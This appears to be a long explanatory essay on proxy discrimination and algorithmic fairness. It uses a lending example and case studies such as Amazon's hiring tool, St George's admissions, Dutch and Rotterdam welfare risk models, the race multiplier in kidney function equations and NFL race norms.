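*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) applies the idea to machine learning under the name "train then mask" and gives a test for whether other features are standing in for a deleted attribute. The builder trains the most accurate model possible with the attribute included and notes how it ranks people *within* each group. If a model without the attribute (the blind model) reverses that ranking, or separates people whom the full model scored equally, other features are probably standing in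 for the attribute. In B, two high savers on either side of the district line have equal scores in the full model but differ by 7.5 points in the blind one, so the blind model fails. The test does not catch every case, because a model that uses only savings ranks high savers above low savers in both groups, as the full model does, and so passes even though its weight on savings is inflated to 44 points.

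Ghili and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models, the most accurate model that passes this test and treats people with the same features alike makes the same decisions as the full model with the attribute fixed at one value for everyone and all scores shifted by a constant. The class covers models that combine the other features into one number before bringing in the attribute, as linear and logistic regression do. The proof would not apply if savings mattered more in one group than in the other.

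All these methods rest on the assumption that the attribute's own weight should be removed. If B's high savers really repaid only 80% of the time, averaging would score them 5 points too high and A's high savers 5 points too low. Ghili and colleagues accept these errors, saying that no method for removing proxy effects, including theirs, keeps scores equally accurate for every group. In some models, the attribute also helps the group that the law protects. The builder therefore has to find what causes the 10-point difference before choosing a remedy.

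### Deleting the proxies as well

A developer could go further and delete every feature that correlates with the attribute. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight risk tools that American police, courts and parole boards use. None includes race, and six also leave out education, employment or both. All eight keep some measure of past crime, which also correlates with race. Yang and Dobbie found no clear principle behind these choices. They doubt that a tool could work without any correlates of race, because hardly any inputs would be left. They also point out that deleting a correlate discards whatever it predicts independently of race.

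Deleting only some of the proxies can increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) reports an experiment on an artificial dataset in which two features jointly carried information about group membership and the outcome depended on their product. Removing one of the two features and retraining raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

Words in résumés acted as proxies for gender in Amazon's hiring software. The company began building it in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Amazon created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognize some 50,000 terms from résumés received over ten years, most of them from men.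 By 2015 the company had realized that the scores for technical jobs favored men. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing various programming languages, and favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

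Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the people Dastin interviewed said the models might still sort candidates in other ways that could prove discriminatory. Their concern was reasonable, since few people would have listed "executed" as a word that reveals an applicant's sex, but Dastin gives no figures for how much bias remained after the edits. The models also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

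### What makes a variable a proxy

If almost everything correlates with race or sex, calling a variable a proxy because of that correlation alone conveys little information. Tschantz compared other researchers' definitions of a proxy and found that they combine several separate relationships. *Capacity* is how well the variable predicts the protected attribute. *Use* means that changing the variable changes the model's output. *Impact* means that the outputs differ between groups, and the use is *consequential* if it produces that difference. Tschantz also asks whether the model uses the variable because it carries information about the attribute or because the attribute itself is missing.

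These come apart in the lender's blind model, the one trained on savings and district.

| | Savings | District |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: correct guesses of group from this variable alone | 70% | 90% |
| Use: effect on the score | 41.6 points | 7.5 points |
| Consequence: fall in the 22.6-point gap if everyone gets the average value | 16.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Effect on the score after retraining with group included | 40 points | 0 |

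Savings account for most of the gap, but only 1.6 of their 41.6 points come from acting as a proxy for group membership. The district accounts for less of the gap, entirely as a proxy. An auditor concerned with outcomes would look at savings first, while one concerned with indirect use of group membership would look at the district.

Capacity is harder to determine than the table suggests because it depends on the population and on the other columns in the data. Tschantz imagines a variable that correlates with a protected attribute in the United States as a whole and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia. The language people speak at home predicts whether they are immigrants much better when the data also include their country of residence. Capacity is also not always enough to make a variable a proxy. A genetic test for the sickle-cell trait correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it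 a proxy for race in a model that predicts sickle-cell anemia.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) treats capacity and use as the two main elements of proxy discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz, in the *Iowa Law Review*, require that the variable be useful at least partly *because* it burdens a protected group. In one of their examples, an insurer finds that membership of a certain Facebook group predicts claims. If the members joined because they have a genetic predisposition to cancer, membership would probably stop predicting claims in a model that included the predisposition. One remedy they list is to require models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables, as Pope and Sydnor's method does.

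The test in the last row of the table follows the same reasoning and involves retraining the model with the protected attribute to see whether the suspect variable loses its weight. Tschantz warns that this test can fail when two variables predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, which discourages large weights, would split the weight evenly between two identical columns, so each would appear to be a proxy for the other. Lasso regression, which tends to drop redundant columns, might keep either one.

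Tschantz concludes that no set of these relationships is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The label becomes more apt as more of them hold and as they grow stronger, but there is no natural cutoff, and a rule against every proxy would "disallow almost all classification". Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a comparative test that needs no cutoff. A decision tool passes if it has the weakest total proxy power among the alternatives. This test would favor dropping the district, but someone would still have to decide whether savings are a fair reason to refuse a loan.

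### Drawing the paths from group to outcome

Causal approaches to fairness address that decision directly. The builder draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, finds every path from the protected attribute to the decision, and judges which paths are objectionable. In the lending example, one path runs straight from group to the officers' verdicts. Another runs from group through the refused mortgages to savings, and then to the score. In the blind model, a third runs from group to district to score.

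The strictest rule objects to all of them. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. With *G* for group, *X* for the other features and Ŷ for the prediction, the condition is

P(Ŷ_g(U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_g′(U) = y | X = x, G = g).

*U* stands for background factors, such as luck, that neither *G* nor *X* causes. The left side is the chance that someone with features *x* in group *g* gets prediction *y*. The right side is the chance that the same person would get *y* if their group had been *g′*, with *U* unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes this formula as keeping everything else equal, but it holds only the background factors equal. Savings may change, since group affects them.

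To apply the rule, the lender has to assume what people's savings would have been in the other group. Suppose luck and thrift give each person a rank within their group, and the top 70% in A and the top 30% in B end up with high savings. The middle 40% of each group would then have high savings if they were in A and low savings if they were in B. Any score that rises with savings treats these people differently depending on their group, so every model in the first table fails.

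If the lender knows only whether savings are high or low, the rule forces it to lend by lottery, with the same chance for every applicant. A's low savers would also have been low savers in B, and B's high savers would also have been high savers in A, so the chance of a loan at each savings level must be the same in both groups. Four in seven of A's high savers would have been low savers in B, so high and low savers must also have the same chance.

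The lender can do better with exact savings balances, because it can rank people within each group and approve the top half of each. To do this, it must know everyone's group. Compared with approving all 1,000 high savers, this replaces 200 high savers from A with 200 low savers from B and adds about 80 defaults.

*Path-specific fairness* lets the builder object to some paths and accept others. If the lender accepts the path through savings, the condition is

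P(Ŷ(g′, S(g)) = y | S = s, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g, S(g)) = y | S = s, G = g),

where *S*(*g*) is the savings the person has in their actual group. The first entry in each bracket after Ŷ is the group that applies along all the other paths, including the one through the district. The formula changes the group along those paths and keeps savings as they are. Pope and Sydnor's model satisfies this condition, and the blind model with the district does not. The blind model that uses only savings also satisfies it, despite the 4 points of prejudice in its weight, because the condition concerns what would change a prediction and ignores how training arrived at the weights. A builder who relies on it still needs to check for omitted-variable bias.

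If the lender instead objects to the savings path because B's families couldn't get mortgages, *S*(*g*) on the left becomes *S*(*g′*), and the condition becomes counterfactual fairness again. To choose between the two versions, the lender has to decide whether the savings gap counts as a bias, and can't do so from the data alone.

### Objections to switching someone's group

Both definitions depend on imagining the same person in a different group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake for a characteristic such as sex. A causal diagram represents sex as a separate trait that produces effects, each of which could change while sex stayed the same. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society, so nobody can remove them and leave sex unchanged. In the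 lending example, a history of refused mortgages may be part of what belonging to B means, in which case it is unclear who a member of B "with A's history" would be.

A guide from the Stanford AI Lab lists related worries. Some critics deny that a trait can be a cause if nobody could change it even in principle. Others object that race and sex come before nearly everything else in a person's life, so holding later characteristics fixed distorts the estimated effect of race or sex. Counterfactuals also require strong assumptions about how the data arose, such as the invented ranks above.

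These objections have less force against the direct path, because an experimenter can change what a decision-maker is told about someone. The Stanford guide describes a study in which Datta and colleagues set up 1,000 fresh web browsers, randomly set the gender in Google's ad settings to male or female, and had all of them visit the same job sites. Google showed a career-change ad 1,816 times to the "male" browsers and 311 times to the "female" ones. An experimenter could test the lender's officers in a similar way by changing only the group on an application. The savings path cannot be tested this way because it began with earlier generations.

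Another response is to consider changing the proxy instead of the attribute. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) requires that such a change have no overall effect on the prediction. Suppose living in the district makes it harder to build a credit history, which lowers a resident's score by 5 points. The builder would then give the district a direct weight of plus 5 to cancel the effect. The imagined change is coherent because people can move house. The method still needs a correct causal diagram, and it covers only the proxies the builder lists.

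Defenders of counterfactual fairness also argue that every view of fairness rests on assumptions about how disparities arise. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) argue that a strength of causal models is that they make these assumptions explicit. This is a good answer to people who prefer to compare group averages without stating the causes, but it doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who think the causal diagram misdescribes what a group is.

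### When a causal rule leaves everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, show a more practical problem with several causal definitions of fairness. In their example of college admissions, enforcing these definitions can produce a student body that is both less academically prepared and less diverse than other natural policies would. The rules can therefore harm the groups they were meant to protect.

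The lender's lottery shows how this can happen. If the lender gives everyone a 50% chance, 500 people from each group get loans and about 700 of the 1,000 repay. If it instead approves 500 from each group but takes high savers first, B gets just as many loans and about 820 people repay. Anyone who cares about repayment has reason to prefer the second policy, and anyone who cares only about B's access to credit has no reason to prefer the first. But the second policy breaks the rule, because it approves every high saver in B and only five in seven high savers in A.

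The lottery is so wasteful because the lender has only a crude record of savings. If the lender knew exact balances, approving the top half of each group by balance would satisfy counterfactual fairness and also yield 820 repaid loans. So the damage depends partly on how well the data reveal people's background factors, which real data do poorly.

In these cases the policies that pass happen to approve equal shares of both groups, and some researchers have claimed that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as requiring equal approval rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that. Equal rates certainly aren't enough. A lender that approved only the 300 high savers in B and only the 300 low savers in A would clearly be unfair, even though it approved 30% of each group.

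Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest including the value of diversity in the objective that the policy maximizes, instead of ruling out policies that fail a causal test. For example, the lender would have to decide how many extra defaults it would accept for each additional loan to B, and could then approve low savers in B as long as defaults stayed within that limit. This method doesn't require imagining how an applicant would have fared as a member of another group.

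## When a protected attribute in the model does harm, and when it helps

A lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to if it wants to approve the top half of each group, or even just count how many loans each group gets. A rule that kept the group column out of the lender's computers would prevent both. So the model's builder needs to decide what the column is for. It can be a *predictor*, which raises or lowers people's scores according to their group. It can *correct a measurement* that means different things in different groups. It can set separate *thresholds*, the scores people need for approval. Or it can *test* the results without affecting any decision.

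| Use | What would justify it | What makes it improper |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Trustworthy labels show a real difference that the other features miss, and ignoring it would hurt someone | The labels contain old prejudice, or the score puts people under suspicion for what others in their group did |
| Correction | The same reading means different things in different groups, and nobody has a better measurement | Group stands in for something that could be measured directly, or the correction withholds help from people who need it |
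| Threshold | Someone has openly decided to share out a benefit differently and knows the cost | It hides a preference, or makes up for a bad score that the builder could fix |
| Test | The organization needs to know how each group fares | The data leak into decisions, or nobody accounts for errors in them |

### Sex and surname at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants for interview and wrote a program to choose them the same way. He wanted to save time and make the process more consistent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. In 1979 the program's decisions matched the selection panel's 90–95% of the time, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.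 A non-European name counted 15 points against an applicant, and being a woman counted 3 on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator was running the program. *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020) describes how he asked the administrator to enter the same applicant twice, once as a white man and once as a woman who wasn't white. The man scored 19 and the woman 37. Higher scores were worse, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

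Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination in 1988. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex. A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the finding and revised its admissions process (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). The school also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

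The panel's choices were the labels, so the program's high agreement with the panel showed only that Franglen had copied its judgments well, including its prejudice. The school had treated that agreement as evidence that the program worked. Other schools may have been worse. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, which had no such program to inspect. Nobody could compare those figures with the makeup of the applicant pool, because the application forms didn't record race. The Commission therefore recommended recording race, which should not have affected the scores but was needed to check the selection for bias.

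### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits system

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs, and anyone who lives there legally and works or studies can claim. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to find claims that might be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model from government documents and an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator. The model's developers compared past claims that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored each new claim on several dozen risk factors, one of which was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". People who weren't Dutch got higher risk scores. The tax authority suspended payments to the claimants it selected, and an official reviewed their files without being told why their scores were high.

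The Dutch government told Amnesty that the model's use of citizenship didn't make nationality a risk factor. This is a weak defense, since a Dutch and a non-Dutch parent with otherwise identical claims could get different scores. Citizenship would have been fair to check if parents had needed it to qualify for the benefit, but they didn't.

A review could ruin a family, because officials could reclaim everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. If officials had labeled parents as fraudsters and wanted more than €3,000 back, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parents repay in installments. Some families lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By that summer, 42,000 parents and caregivers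 had come forward.

It is unclear how many of these families the model had selected. Officials also searched for nationalities by hand. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian claimants, they investigated all 6,047 claimants of that nationality. The harsh repayment rules would have hurt families however officials had chosen them, but nationality made some people more likely to face those rules.

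The tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It told the regulator that it had stopped using the data in the risk model in October 2018 and had deleted them by mid-2020, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. The regulator called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" and fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

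### Sex, age and language in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data and published its findings with WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighborhood and about 20 measures of language, mostly of how well someone knew Dutch. It left out ethnicity, but the language inputs were a strong proxy for it. Another 54 inputs came from caseworkers' subjective judgments. For comment fields, the model used only whether the field was filled in, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The city referred the top tenth of the ranking for investigation, which could include a home visit where officials counted the toothbrushes.

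To isolate the effect of sex, the reporters made two copies of the data, one listing everyone as male and the other listing everyone as female, and scored both. Being female raised the average score by almost 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Actual women scored only 0.01 higher than actual men, because other characteristics partly offset this effect. Comparing the average scores of actual men and women would therefore have understated the effect of sex. Even small differences in score can move people a long way up a ranking. WIRED found that changing the sex of a typical 30-year-old man moved him 4,542 places closer to an investigation. When the reporters gave everyone poor Dutch, 2.2 times as many people crossed the high-risk threshold as when they gave everyone good Dutch.

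The city refused to release the labels, so outsiders can't check whether the people it flagged really broke the rules more often, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The label combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes on forms, which people with poor Dutch are presumably more likely to make. The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, some at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Being young raised scores more than any other characteristic, even though only 52 people in the training data were under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880.

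The model also brought Rotterdam little benefit. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined its performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing". WIRED reported in a companion article that the city changed the inputs four times, then suspended the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the city could have found the biases before using the model by examining its categories against Dutch welfare history. That seems right about sex and language, which were visible in the list of inputs, but not about the 52 young people. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam later built a welfare model with 15 inputs, none of which named sex or race.

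The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Dutch state commission against discrimination called for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling. The commission wants it halted until safeguards are in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### When leaving the attribute out does the harm

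Banning protected attributes as predictors sometimes hurts people, even though these cases make a ban look sensible. Women commit fewer new crimes than men with similar records. Suppose that, among people with the same record, police rearrest 30% of women and 50% of men, and there are four men for every woman. A model that doesn't use sex as a predictor would give everyone a 46% risk of rearrest, which overstates the risk for women by 16 percentage points and understates it for men by 4.

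The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered this argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that took his sex into account. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated sex as a risk factor or only used it to compare men with other men. The court rejected his challenge, reasoning that including sex serves defendants as well as the courts if it makes the score more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex. In Broward County, Florida, however, COMPAS didn't fully adjust for sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that women there reoffended about as often as men whose scores were two points lower on the ten-point scale.

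Greater accuracy doesn't fully resolve Loomis's objection. A man who would never reoffend still gets a higher score because of what other men did. Leaving sex out of the model doesn't avoid this problem, since women then get higher scores because of what men did. The accuracy argument also depends on having an accurate label. If police are more likely to arrest men than women for the same conduct, part of the measured difference between the sexes is an error.

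Including a protected attribute can also help when a feature is recorded less accurately for one group. Suppose that 200 of the 700 people recorded as low savers in group B really have high savings, which they keep in informal clubs that banks don't record. Those 200 repay 90% of the time and the other 500 repay 50% of the time, so 430 of the 700 repay, or 61%, compared with 50% of group A's low savers. A model that doesn't use group predicts a 58% chance of repayment for every low saver. A lender that required a 60% chance would reject them all, but it would approve the low savers in B if the model included group.

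Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality*, found this pattern in medicine. They studied 77,836 American adults without colorectal cancer and predicted who would develop it. Family history is an important warning sign, but records of it are less reliable for Black people and predicted their cancers less well. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black people in the high-risk group, which could get more of them screened. A clinic might need race less if it had better family histories, just as the lender could stop using group membership if it collected statements from the savings clubs.

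*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes the broadest case for including a protected attribute. The researchers used a national survey that followed American pupils from 1988 into college, and trained models to predict which Black and White students would get good college grades. For any given share of Black students admitted, selecting students with the model that included race produced a class with better predicted grades than selecting them with the model that left it out. The model without race misranked Black applicants relative to one another, because grades and test scores predicted success differently for Black and White students. By including race, a college could therefore have admitted more Black students, and stronger ones.

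They also prove that a college that wants both good grades and more Black students should use the same predictions as a college that wants only good grades, and then set a different cutoff for each group. This keeps the prediction separate from the decision about whom to favor. Separate cutoffs are easier to defend if the college states what it wants to achieve and what it will give up, though the law may still forbid them. They are a poor way to compensate for a faulty score, because they adjust for everyone in a group by the same amount and don't correct the ranking within the group.

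The result depends on the grades being a trustworthy label. At St George's, the labels were the selectors' decisions, so a model that included race would have learned their prejudice more precisely. The college data also cover only people who went to college, so they provide little information about applicants every college rejected.

### The race multiplier in kidney tests

Creatinine is a waste product, made mostly by muscle, that the kidneys remove from the blood. A high level suggests that they are working badly, but it also depends on a person's muscle and diet. Doctors want to know the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood plasma. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine. For a man with raised creatinine, in micromoles per liter, a widely used equation from 2009 was

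GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 79.6)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

A 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 327 has an estimated kidney function of 17.4 if he isn't Black and 20.1 if he is. In the United States, a patient can start to collect waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so he qualifies only with the non-Black estimate. To qualify, a Black patient had to deteriorate until the formula gave 17.3 before the race multiplier was applied (20 ÷ 1.159).

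The multiplier came from studies in which the measured GFR of Black participants was on average 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, explain why many doctors came to distrust it. An earlier equation, from 1999, had a multiplier of 1.21, based on 187 Black patients whose race the study staff had assigned, probably from skin color. Its developers suggested that Black people have more muscle, citing studies with serious flaws. The 2009 equation also performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and its multiplier overestimated the kidney function of people with African ancestry in Europe. Laboratories applied an average from certain studies to everyone they classed as Black.

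The mistake mattered because Black Americans develop kidney failure two to four times as often as White Americans. Mohottige and colleagues discuss a study of 1,658 Black patients in which removing the multiplier brought patients to the transplant threshold 1.9 years sooner. Another study estimated that about a million more Black adults would be diagnosed with chronic kidney disease without the multiplier. Defenders of the multiplier replied that lower estimates of kidney function could also harm Black patients, because doctors might give them too little chemotherapy, withhold the diabetes drug metformin or exclude them from clinical trials.

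In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organizations recommended a new equation, fitted without race. It estimates a GFR of 18.5 for the 55-year-old man, whatever his race. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues compared the estimates from each option with directly measured GFR. The table gives the median errors in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size.

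| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Taking race out of the equation widened the gap in error between groups from 3.2 points to 7.5. The new equation splits the error between Black patients and everyone else. The case for the change therefore rests on benefits other than making creatinine equally accurate for everyone. Estimates for Black patients now tend to be too low, so these patients get specialist care and transplants sooner, and doctors no longer have to decide who counts as Black.

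Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, reduces the conflict because it depends less on diet and muscle than creatinine does. A 2024 review, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, describes research in which race made no difference to the accuracy of estimates based on cystatin C. Inker and colleagues found that equations using both substances, without race, were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between groups.

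### What happened after the multiplier went

The change may harm patients outside the United States and those who aren't Black. *When equations disagree* found that up to 29% of the patients in its cohort no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the 2021 equation, and warned of late diagnoses. But *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a 2026 study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, found that the new equation changed the classification of kidney disease very little. The results may differ because most adults in a general population have healthy kidneys and aren't near a cutoff.

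Changing the equation didn't restore the years of waiting time that patients had already lost. In January 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American waiting list, began requiring hospitals to backdate the waiting time of affected patients, according to the national transplant registry, SRTR (2024). The rule in OPTN (2025) covers candidates registered as Black who once had an estimate above 20 with the race multiplier and would have had 20 or less without it. The remedy has to use race to find the patients whom the old equation harmed.

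By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*, which summarizes a study of 181,314 candidates. The median gain was 1.7 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began and then leveled off. According to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, the researchers say that hospitals have applied the policy unevenly and that Black patients still don't get transplants equitably. Official monitoring in OPTN (2024) found that a Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year of registration had risen by 3.2 percentage points, though a before-and-after comparison can't separate the policy's effect from other changes.

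Many patients missed out because they lacked the necessary laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant center, only 109 regained waiting time, and 104 did not have the records. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings gained time in the policy's first year, according to CU Anschutz.

Race also affected the supply of kidneys. OPTN rates donated kidneys on an index that predicts how long they will last. The index gave kidneys from Black donors a worse rating until late 2024, when OPTN removed race and hepatitis C from it. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* found that surgeons then used 71.5% of Black donors' kidneys, up from 66.9%, and 72.1% of other donors' kidneys, up from 70.1%. Within every band of the index, surgeons used a smaller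 share of Black donors' kidneys than before, but the overall share rose because far fewer of these kidneys were in the worst band, where surgeons reject most of them.

### Race norms in the NFL concussion settlement

The National Football League (NFL) agreed to pay retired players who had developed dementia or other brain diseases, under a settlement that took effect in 2017. To judge whether a player's mind had declined, doctors compared his test scores with those expected of a healthy person like him. Many doctors used norms in which the expected scores were lower for Black people.

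Such norms convert a raw score into a standard one:

standard score = 50 + 10 × (raw score − group average) ÷ group spread.

Suppose the expected average raw score is 100 for White players and 93 for Black players, with a standard deviation of 14 for both. Each raw score is converted to a scale on which the expected average for the player's race is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, and an adjusted score below 37 counts as impaired. With a raw score of 79, a White player gets an adjusted score of 35 and qualifies for payment, while a Black player gets 40 and doesn't.

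Neuropsychologists developed these norms to protect people from false diagnoses. Healthy people who went to bad schools often do poorly on such tests, and a doctor who ignored this could tell them they had dementia. In the settlement, the same correction denied players money. Race was also a crude substitute for each player's own score from before his injuries, which the doctors didn't have.

Two retired players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. The NFL agreed to drop the race norms in 2021, and a federal judge approved the new rules in 2022. That August, the Associated Press reported that 61 of the first 646 Black players whose tests the administrators rescored now qualified as having early to moderate dementia, and that nearly 250 more had milder decline that entitled them to further tests and treatment.

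### Testing the results when nobody recorded race

Using a protected attribute only to test a model's results is the easiest to defend, because it changes nobody's score. Rotterdam could have done more of this testing, since its model's code included a check for over-represented groups that the city never ran. The city did run similar tests and found bias that it couldn't remove. In July 2026 the Dutch standards institute published methods for testing profiling algorithms for discrimination, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026).

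Many organizations don't know their customers' race, so analysts estimate it. The usual American method, from Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods. For groups A and B, surname *s* and district *d*, it calculates

P(B | *s*, *d*) = P(B | *s*) P(*d* | B) ÷ [P(B | *s*) P(*d* | B) + P(A | *s*) P(*d* | A)].

Suppose 20% of people with a certain surname belong to B, and 90% of B and 10% of A live in the district. For someone with that surname, the formula gives a probability of belonging to B of 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, if they live in the district and less than 3% if they live elsewhere. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. It also works better for some groups than others. Many Black and White Americans share surnames, so their estimates depend heavily on address and are often wrong for Black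 people in mostly White areas.

An analyst can use these probabilities in at least three ways. The simplest is to assign everyone to their likelier group. Another is to count people in fractions, so that someone with a 90% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.9 of a member. A third is a regression, which divides the difference in approval rates between places by the difference in the chance of belonging to B. The table applies all three to two of the lender's rules, with probabilities based on address alone. People in the district have a 90% chance of belonging to B, and everyone else has a 10% chance.

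| Gap in approval rates, in points | Lender approves all high savers | Lender uses savings and district |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Likelier group | 32.0 | 66.0 |
| Fractions | 25.6 | 52.8 |
| Regression | 40.0 | 82.5 |

When the lender considers only savings, assigning people to their likelier group understates the approval gap, because it puts some of A's approved applicants in B and some of B's rejected applicants in A. When the lender also marks down the district, the same method overstates the gap, because it counts everyone in the district as B, including members of A whom the lender rejected because of their address. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) compared this method with splitting each person between groups by probability, using mortgage applications. Assigning people to one group generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied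 a lot with the cutoff for assignment, while splitting them tended to understate it.

An analyst can turn these opposite errors into a range. The true gap lies between the fractional and regression estimates if members of B do worse than members of A with the same estimated probability, and if, within each group, people with a higher probability of belonging to B do no better than people with a lower one. Elzayn and colleagues used this reasoning to get their range for the racial gap in US tax audits. To check the two conditions, the analyst needs to know some people's actual race, which an organization can often learn by asking a sample of volunteers or linking a few records to another source.

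### Questions that decide whether a use is defensible

1. What will the attribute change: a score, a reading, a cutoff or only a report? If a report would do, there is no reason to let it affect decisions.
2. Are the labels equally trustworthy for every group? If not, a model that includes the attribute can learn the error.
3. What does the attribute stand in for, and what would it cost to measure that directly?
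4. Who is hurt if the adjustment is wrong, and who is hurt without it? An error that sends someone for cancer screening is easier to accept than one that stops a family's income.
5. Who decided which group each person belongs to, and how often are they wrong?
6. Can the people affected find out that the attribute counted, and contest the result?

The lender could apply this test to its own plans. If it knew that bank records leave out the savings clubs, it could defend adding the group column to the model for now, since that would correct a known error and help creditworthy applicants in B. It should also ask applicants for club statements, and drop the column once enough of them supply these. But if B's branch had misfiled repayments, the model would learn the branch's error from the same column, so the lender has to check the branch's books before adding it.

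## Deciding which disparities to correct, and by which measure

Suppose the lender checks the branch's books, collects the savings clubs' statements, and finds that its original table was right. The model predicts repayment accurately without using anyone's group, and the lender still approves 70% of A and 30% of B. Since there is no error left to correct, whether the lender should narrow the gap is a moral question, which begins with whether an accurate prediction can wrong anyone.

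### The duty not to compound injustice

The legal scholar Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that it can. Hellman writes mainly about cases like the lender's savings column, in which accurate data record the effects of injustice.

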